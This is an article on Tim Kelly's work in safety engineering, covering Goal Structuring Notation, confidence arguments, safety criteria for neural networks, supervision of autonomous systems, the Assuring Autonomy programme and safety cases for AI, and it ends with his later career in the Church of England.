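In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues published a technical response to bloated safety arguments, *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They thought that safety cases grew too large because writers mixed explanations of how the design controlled a hazard with reasons to trust the evidence, such as the quality of the testing. Writers included anything that might bear on safety, so the arguments rambled and their weaknesses were easy to miss. They noted that Haddon-Cave had highlighted many of these problems.

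They proposed splitting the material in two. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards. A separate confidence argument explains why anyone should believe it. Black rectangles on the links of the GSN diagram, which the authors call assurance claim points, show where the two connect. There are three kinds of link to justify:

- **From a claim to its sub-claims:** would they really be enough to establish the main claim?
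- **From a claim or strategy to its context:** is the hazard list, for example, complete and right for this system?
- **From a claim to its evidence:** is this the right kind of test, and did the testers carry it out properly?

At each point, the engineer gives reasons to believe the link, identifies the remaining gaps in knowledge, and argues that those gaps are acceptable. The authors call such a gap an assurance deficit. The engineer judges it by how likely it is to hide evidence against the claim and how much that evidence would damage the rest of the argument.

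Their example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument covers five hazards, including too much insulin and electric shock, and relies on the pump's design document. One assurance deficit is that the word processor might have corrupted the document. They accept this gap because nobody has reported such faults in the software and tests on the finished pump would probably expose any error. Another is that a patient might have altered the pump, so that the document no longer describes it. They argue that patients are generally responsible, that there are no reports of tampering, and that the pump's own checks would very probably reveal it.

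This could also create a lot of work. In the example, two levels of an incomplete argument already have ten assurance claim points, and each needs its own confidence argument. The authors conceded that covering every point might be impractical in a large safety case, and suggested concentrating on the claims that matter most for reducing risk. They reported from preliminary experience that the core safety argument became clearer and shorter, but they gave no measurements, and the total paperwork may not shrink even if the core argument does.

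York's 2021 case study presents confidence arguments as an answer to key weaknesses in the Nimrod safety case. A confidence argument could have helped with one weakness, because an engineer would have had to justify the list of hazards explicitly. But the people preparing the safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe and did not involve those who flew and maintained it. They could have written a confidence argument with the same assumptions.

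### Safety as a bought-in service

By 2020 Kelly's main worry about the future of his field was similar to Haddon-Cave's. He told the SCSC Newsletter that system safety was becoming a commodity, something "we pay others to do for us", when the organisations that design and operate a system should be thinking seriously about its safety themselves.

York's 2014 case study treats demand for GSN in job advertisements, and the fact that safety consultancies commonly offer it as a service, as signs of its impact. This evidence fits awkwardly with Haddon-Cave's account of back-office work. Consultants can use GSN well, particularly when designers and operators take part, but the adoption figures do not distinguish such use from the work he described.

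In the 2020 speech, Kelly also warned against giving safety too much weight, and said that safety cases, and even GSN, "are not the be all and end all". He recalled that the computer scientist John Knight and his student Patrick Graydon had tried to base the whole development of an artificial heart device on its safety case. This failed because the aim of a safety case is to keep reducing risk, and the surest way to do that is to build nothing. Kelly thought engineers still lacked good tools for weighing safety against several other goals at once.

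### Is there evidence that GSN makes systems safer?

No study has shown that GSN makes systems safer, and the evidence that safety cases of any kind do so is weak. Habli and colleagues, who worked at York and had no obvious reason to play down the benefits, found little serious research on whether the effort of producing a safety case would do more good elsewhere. The main study of effectiveness, by Rinehart and others in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Reports from successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

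Support for the narrower claim that GSN makes arguments easier to follow also comes largely from people who use or develop it. The claim is plausible, especially when GSN is compared with the tangled prose Kelly criticised in 2003. But a clear argument improves safety only if someone notices a problem in it and then changes the system or how people use it.

Critics have also argued that safety cases can do harm. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson warned of confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe may look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. Habli and colleagues considered this objection credible. They rejected the complaint that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, although the Nimrod's came decades after the aircraft's design. Other critics, including Alan Wassyng, thought that detailed standards for each industry might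 be a better use of the effort.

Habli and colleagues sketched a study that could help settle the matter for aircraft software. It would compare a GSN safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the free-text records that an aviation software standard requires, then count the safety events that software caused over five years of operation. They expected this to be expensive and were unsure whether industry would pay for it. They thought observing engineers at work on real projects was more practical.

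## What did Kelly do on autonomous and AI systems, and what is his role now?

Kelly's research on AI began with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Developers choose a network's structure, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs for the examples are close to right. An engineer can read the code of ordinary software and base a safety argument on it, but nobody writes down the rule that a neural network follows, so the engineer has nothing comparable to read.

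### Safety criteria for neural networks

Kelly took up this problem in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2003 paper written with Zeshan Kurd, a colleague in York's computer science department. Medicine, industry and defence already used neural networks, but only in advisory roles. According to Kurd and Kelly, this was because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for one. Researchers had concentrated on making networks more accurate, for instance by combining several that worked in different ways. A better test score did not show what function a network had learnt, and Kurd and Kelly thought that a highly critical application would need arguments from analysis as well as testing.

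They drew their proposal in GSN. Its top goal is that a network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting, and four criteria support this goal. Such a network might, for example, set the fuel flow in an aircraft engine from temperature and pressure readings.

- **It has learnt the right function.** The fuel flow for each combination of readings must match what the engineers want. The network may cover only part of the desired function, if the engineers can find and deal with all the hazards in that part.
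- **Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable.** A network that goes on learning in service can forget what it learnt earlier. If the engine spends a winter in a cold climate, adapting to the cold must not spoil the network's responses to heat.
- **It tolerates faults in its inputs.** A fault here means an input outside the specified set, such as an impossible temperature from a broken sensor. The network must detect and suppress the input, or keep both its output and its weights in a safe state. Kurd and Kelly made this criterion optional, because its importance depends on the application.
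- **It does not create hazardous outputs.** This has to hold whatever the input. One possible solution is a monitor that blocks any fuel flow outside fixed bounds.

An engineer can put bounds on a network's output without understanding the network, but this is not enough to meet the last criterion. A fuel flow within the bounds can still be wrong for that moment in the flight. Ruling this out takes evidence that the network has learnt the right function, and Kurd and Kelly did not think engineers could get enough of it by feeding in inputs and watching the outputs. They wanted a way to look inside the network and connect its weights or neurons to something meaningful, but in a typical network of the time, the behaviour was scattered across the weights in a way that nobody could follow.

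Both criteria also work only if someone can specify the right behaviour. Kurd and Kelly defined a hazardous output as one outside a specified set or the target function. Engineers can specify this for fuel flow because they understand the physics. It is much harder for pedestrian recognition, where people generally use a network because they cannot write down what a pedestrian looks like. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that engineers might have only a partial specification and might need further methods to analyse it.

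Kurd and Kelly left all four criteria as undeveloped goals, without evidence, and left the detailed supporting arguments for later. They also saw that the restrictions that made a network easier to justify could remove the reason for using it. If developers let a network learn only before deployment, their safety argument stays valid, but the network can no longer adapt.

### Networks with readable rules

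Kurd and Kelly then tried to design a network that engineers could analyse. *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) applied one to the kind of system that had drawn Kelly into safety work at Rolls-Royce. The network represents its knowledge as fuzzy rules, which can use words like "hot" that are true to a greater or lesser degree. Its response therefore changes gradually, whereas an ordinary rule might cut the fuel when the temperature passes a fixed limit. The design also includes safety constraints to deal with failure modes that engineers have already identified.

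In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), Kurd and Kelly adapted an existing type of network that combines learning with fuzzy rules. They wanted to make analytical arguments possible while keeping the performance that makes networks useful. This responded directly to the problem they had left open in 2003, because engineers can check rules in a way they can't check a table of weights.

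It probably works best for a system such as an engine, which has a small number of inputs that already mean something. A camera image has a huge number of pixels, none of which means much by itself. The large networks behind today's AI systems have the original problem on a far greater scale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the internal mechanisms of such networks as impossible to interpret causally, which rules out safety arguments that depend on understanding each component.

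### People around autonomous machines

Kelly also worked on autonomous systems with Rob Alexander of York and Nicola Herbert of BAE Systems, through a research centre that the Ministry of Defence had set up. They studied where people belong in the safety analysis. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2009), they pointed out that an unmanned aircraft still needs people to supervise it, repair it, share the airspace with it and fetch it when it comes down. They mentioned a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan trying to retrieve a downed drone, and said that engineers often ignored this part of the aircraft's life.

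They warned against answering every hazard with the claim that the operator will prevent it, and thought that a safety case that relies on a supervisor has to include an argument that the supervisor can do the job reliably. They expected supervising a highly autonomous aircraft to be more like operating a nuclear or chemical plant than like piloting. Plant operators struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods, and then have to step in suddenly without enough understanding or practice. Pilots and air traffic controllers mostly avoid this problem because their work keeps them busy.

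They also warned against counting the same safety margin twice. An unmanned aircraft has no crew at risk, so its designers can accept less reliable components and still match the overall safety of a manned aircraft. But designers who do this cannot also use the absence of a crew to justify a less rigorous development process. Over a populated area, the margin may be small to begin with.

The authors also argued that other people need to be able to predict what a machine will do, and thought a system could well be "too clever and flexible to be safe". A car on an empty road is safe on either side, but the Highway Code makes everyone drive on the left so that traffic can flow in both directions. Designers may have to restrict an autonomous system for the same reason, even when it could do its own job better without the restriction.

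As a practical starting point, they proposed treating the machine and one responsible operator as a single system and analysing it in the situations engineers expect it to meet. From the outside, this combination should behave like a manned vehicle, so engineers can set the same top-level requirements for both. They also warned that naming one operator makes it easy to blame that person for everything. They preferred to model the whole system, including the people in it, but few engineers had the methods or training to do so.

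The 2009 paper also discusses human-level AI, which Kelly did not raise in his 2018 presentation on autonomous systems or his 2020 interview with the SCSC Newsletter. He and his co-authors noted that several philosophers and scientists had argued that it was impossible, while others disagreed. They concluded that nobody knew what the future would allow, but that "human thinking still requires human thinkers" and the field was nowhere near a general solution after 40 years of research.

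They described specialised programs that each did one thing, such as identifying objects, and needed a lot of setup for each new task. General-purpose AI models have made that description outdated. The warning about supervisors is less dated, because a more capable machine leaves its supervisor with even less to do between emergencies.

### Kelly's part in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme

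Freezing a network before deployment, as Kurd and Kelly had suggested, does not help with a system whose purpose is to adapt. The University of York says that safety cases traditionally rested on the assumption that engineers could assess the risks before a system went into use, and that this assumption is clearly wrong for a system that changes its behaviour in operation. In 2017 Radu Calinescu, also at York, published a paper with Kelly and four others about "dynamic assurance cases", which engineers can update as the software adapts.

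York made this problem part of a much larger effort, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). The five-year contract began in January 2018, with £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation and about £2 million from the university. The foundation had identified gaps in the assurance and regulation of robots and autonomous systems in an October 2016 review, and the programme was York's response.

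In a September 2018 presentation, *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme*, Kelly set out the questions the programme hoped to answer. One was how engineers can see enough of what an AI system has learnt to assure its safety, much the same problem he and Kurd had described 15 years earlier. Another was whether engineers can reason in advance about learning that happens in operation, or have to do it while the system runs.

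He also asked how to assure a system's normal functions, whereas safety engineers have traditionally concentrated on failures. A driverless car can hit someone even when every part works as designed, if the designers did not foresee the situation. A fault tree that starts from broken components could easily miss this.

The programme planned to work from real applications. Its first five projects covered care robots, construction machinery, factory robots, medication management in an intensive care unit in Derby, and driverless road vehicles. In his slides, Kelly described many of the technical problems as having no known solution and acknowledged that the programme could not produce all the answers itself.

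Kelly's own part is harder to establish. He gave the presentation, which publicly explained the programme's aims. Its team page lists him with McDermid, Ibrahim Habli, Alexander, Richard Hawkins and others, but does not state his task or title within the programme. His employment at York ended in June 2019, about 18 months into the five years. These facts place him in the early team but are not enough to credit him with any particular result.

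The programme completed 26 demonstrator projects and became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy. It also produced AMLAS, a method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), lists AMLAS among the guidance that applicants can consider. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) contains the centre's advice on autonomous systems as a whole. Kelly is not among its seven authors, although he had written papers with several of them.

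### GSN in safety cases for AI

Engineers have continued to use Kelly's methods for autonomous systems. The University of York reports that Uber used GSN in the safety case for its autonomous vehicles and that Pegasus, a German project, adopted York's approach to safety arguments.

York is also still developing the method. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, calls GSN the most commonly used notation for safety arguments and extends Kelly's six steps into a longer process. After breaking down each claim, the engineer looks for reasons why the new claims might be wrong and addresses them before going further. An independent review follows, and the engineer then monitors the system and updates the safety case.

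This responds to the criticism that GSN encourages people to start with the desired answer. In Hawkins's process, the top claim is still that the system is safe, but the engineer treats it as something to investigate. How much this helps depends on how hard the engineer looks for problems, which is why the independent review matters. Hawkins also adds separate arguments about operation and links them to the main argument, so that the people who run a system can find the claims that depend on them. His example is an insulin pump, but he also has in mind newer kinds of system that developers update quickly.

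Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, doubt that the classical approach is enough for modern AI. They credit Kelly with early work on reusable arguments, but think the existing patterns do not cover the risks of the most advanced systems. They organise their own safety cases as claims, arguments and evidence, a structure similar to GSN's, and give three main reasons why AI is different.

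Developers find out what a large model can do only after training it, so a list of hazards from the design stage may omit some that nobody could have discovered at the time. This is a serious problem for any argument that a system is safe because the engineers have dealt with every identified hazard. Several of Kelly's examples are arguments of this kind.

Engineers may also have no correct answers to test against. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders, a task on which competent people can disagree. In such cases, developers often argue that the new system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Kelly made a similar comparison in 2003, when he argued that a car's braking system was safer than existing ones. Those existing brakes had a known safety record, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of the people and systems that developers now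 use as a baseline for AI have never had formal certification.

The third difficulty is that a company often builds its product on a supplier's model, which the supplier can change without notice. Engineers cannot start Kelly and McDermid's method for maintaining a safety case until they learn of the change. The company would need a contract that guarantees notice, or regular tests to detect changes in the model's behaviour.

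Other researchers want AI to help check safety arguments, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) is about using language models to review those written in GSN. Kelly worked on a similar idea before such models existed. In 2015 he co-wrote papers on computer-assisted review of safety arguments and on detecting fallacies in them automatically. A program that reads only the GSN diagram could still miss a hazard that the author left out.

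### Papers since leaving York

Kelly's name has continued to appear on research papers. An automatically compiled bibliography, *Tim Kelly*, lists four papers from 2024 and two from 2025. It may not be fully reliable, because it also includes a 2008 article on the International Telecommunication Union and climate change that is probably by another Tim Kelly. But the six recent titles fit his earlier research. They are mostly about using software to build, check and update safety arguments, and none mentions AI or machine learning.

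In one of these papers, *ACCESS* (2024), Wei, Foster and colleagues address a weakness that Kelly and McDermid had admitted in 1999: a GSN diagram records only some of the links between a safety argument and the engineering work behind it. They connect the argument to the design documents and analyses, so that software can identify which claims a change might affect and check the argument against data from the running system. They tried the method on an autonomous underwater vehicle.

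Kelly is ninth of the ten authors, and the paper lists him in York's computer science department, almost five years after the university's record of his employment ends. The address may show where he did the work, since research can take years to reach a journal. He could also have kept an honorary connection with the department, but the listing alone doesn't show that he holds a post there.

### The Church of England

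Kelly was ordained in 2019 and became Assistant Curate of Beverley Minster, a large medieval church in East Yorkshire. An assistant curate is usually a new member of the clergy who works under a more experienced priest. He did not explain why he changed careers when the SCSC Newsletter interviewed him the following February.

His next post was in the nearby countryside. The Diocese of York's *People on the Move*, a 2022 list of clergy appointments, announced that he would become Interim Priest-in-Charge of Walkington, Bishop Burton, Rowley and Skidby for three years. A priest-in-charge runs a parish or group of parishes without holding the full post of rector or vicar. The Archdeacon of the East Riding was to license him at St Peter's Church in Rowley on 7 June.

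Kelly has since become Rector. The *About Us* page on the parish's Church Near You website calls him "our Rector" and lists him as the first contact. The page is undated, so he may have become Rector when the three years ended in June 2025 or earlier. His four churches are now called The Four Towers Benefice and serve farming and commuter villages just north-west of Hull.
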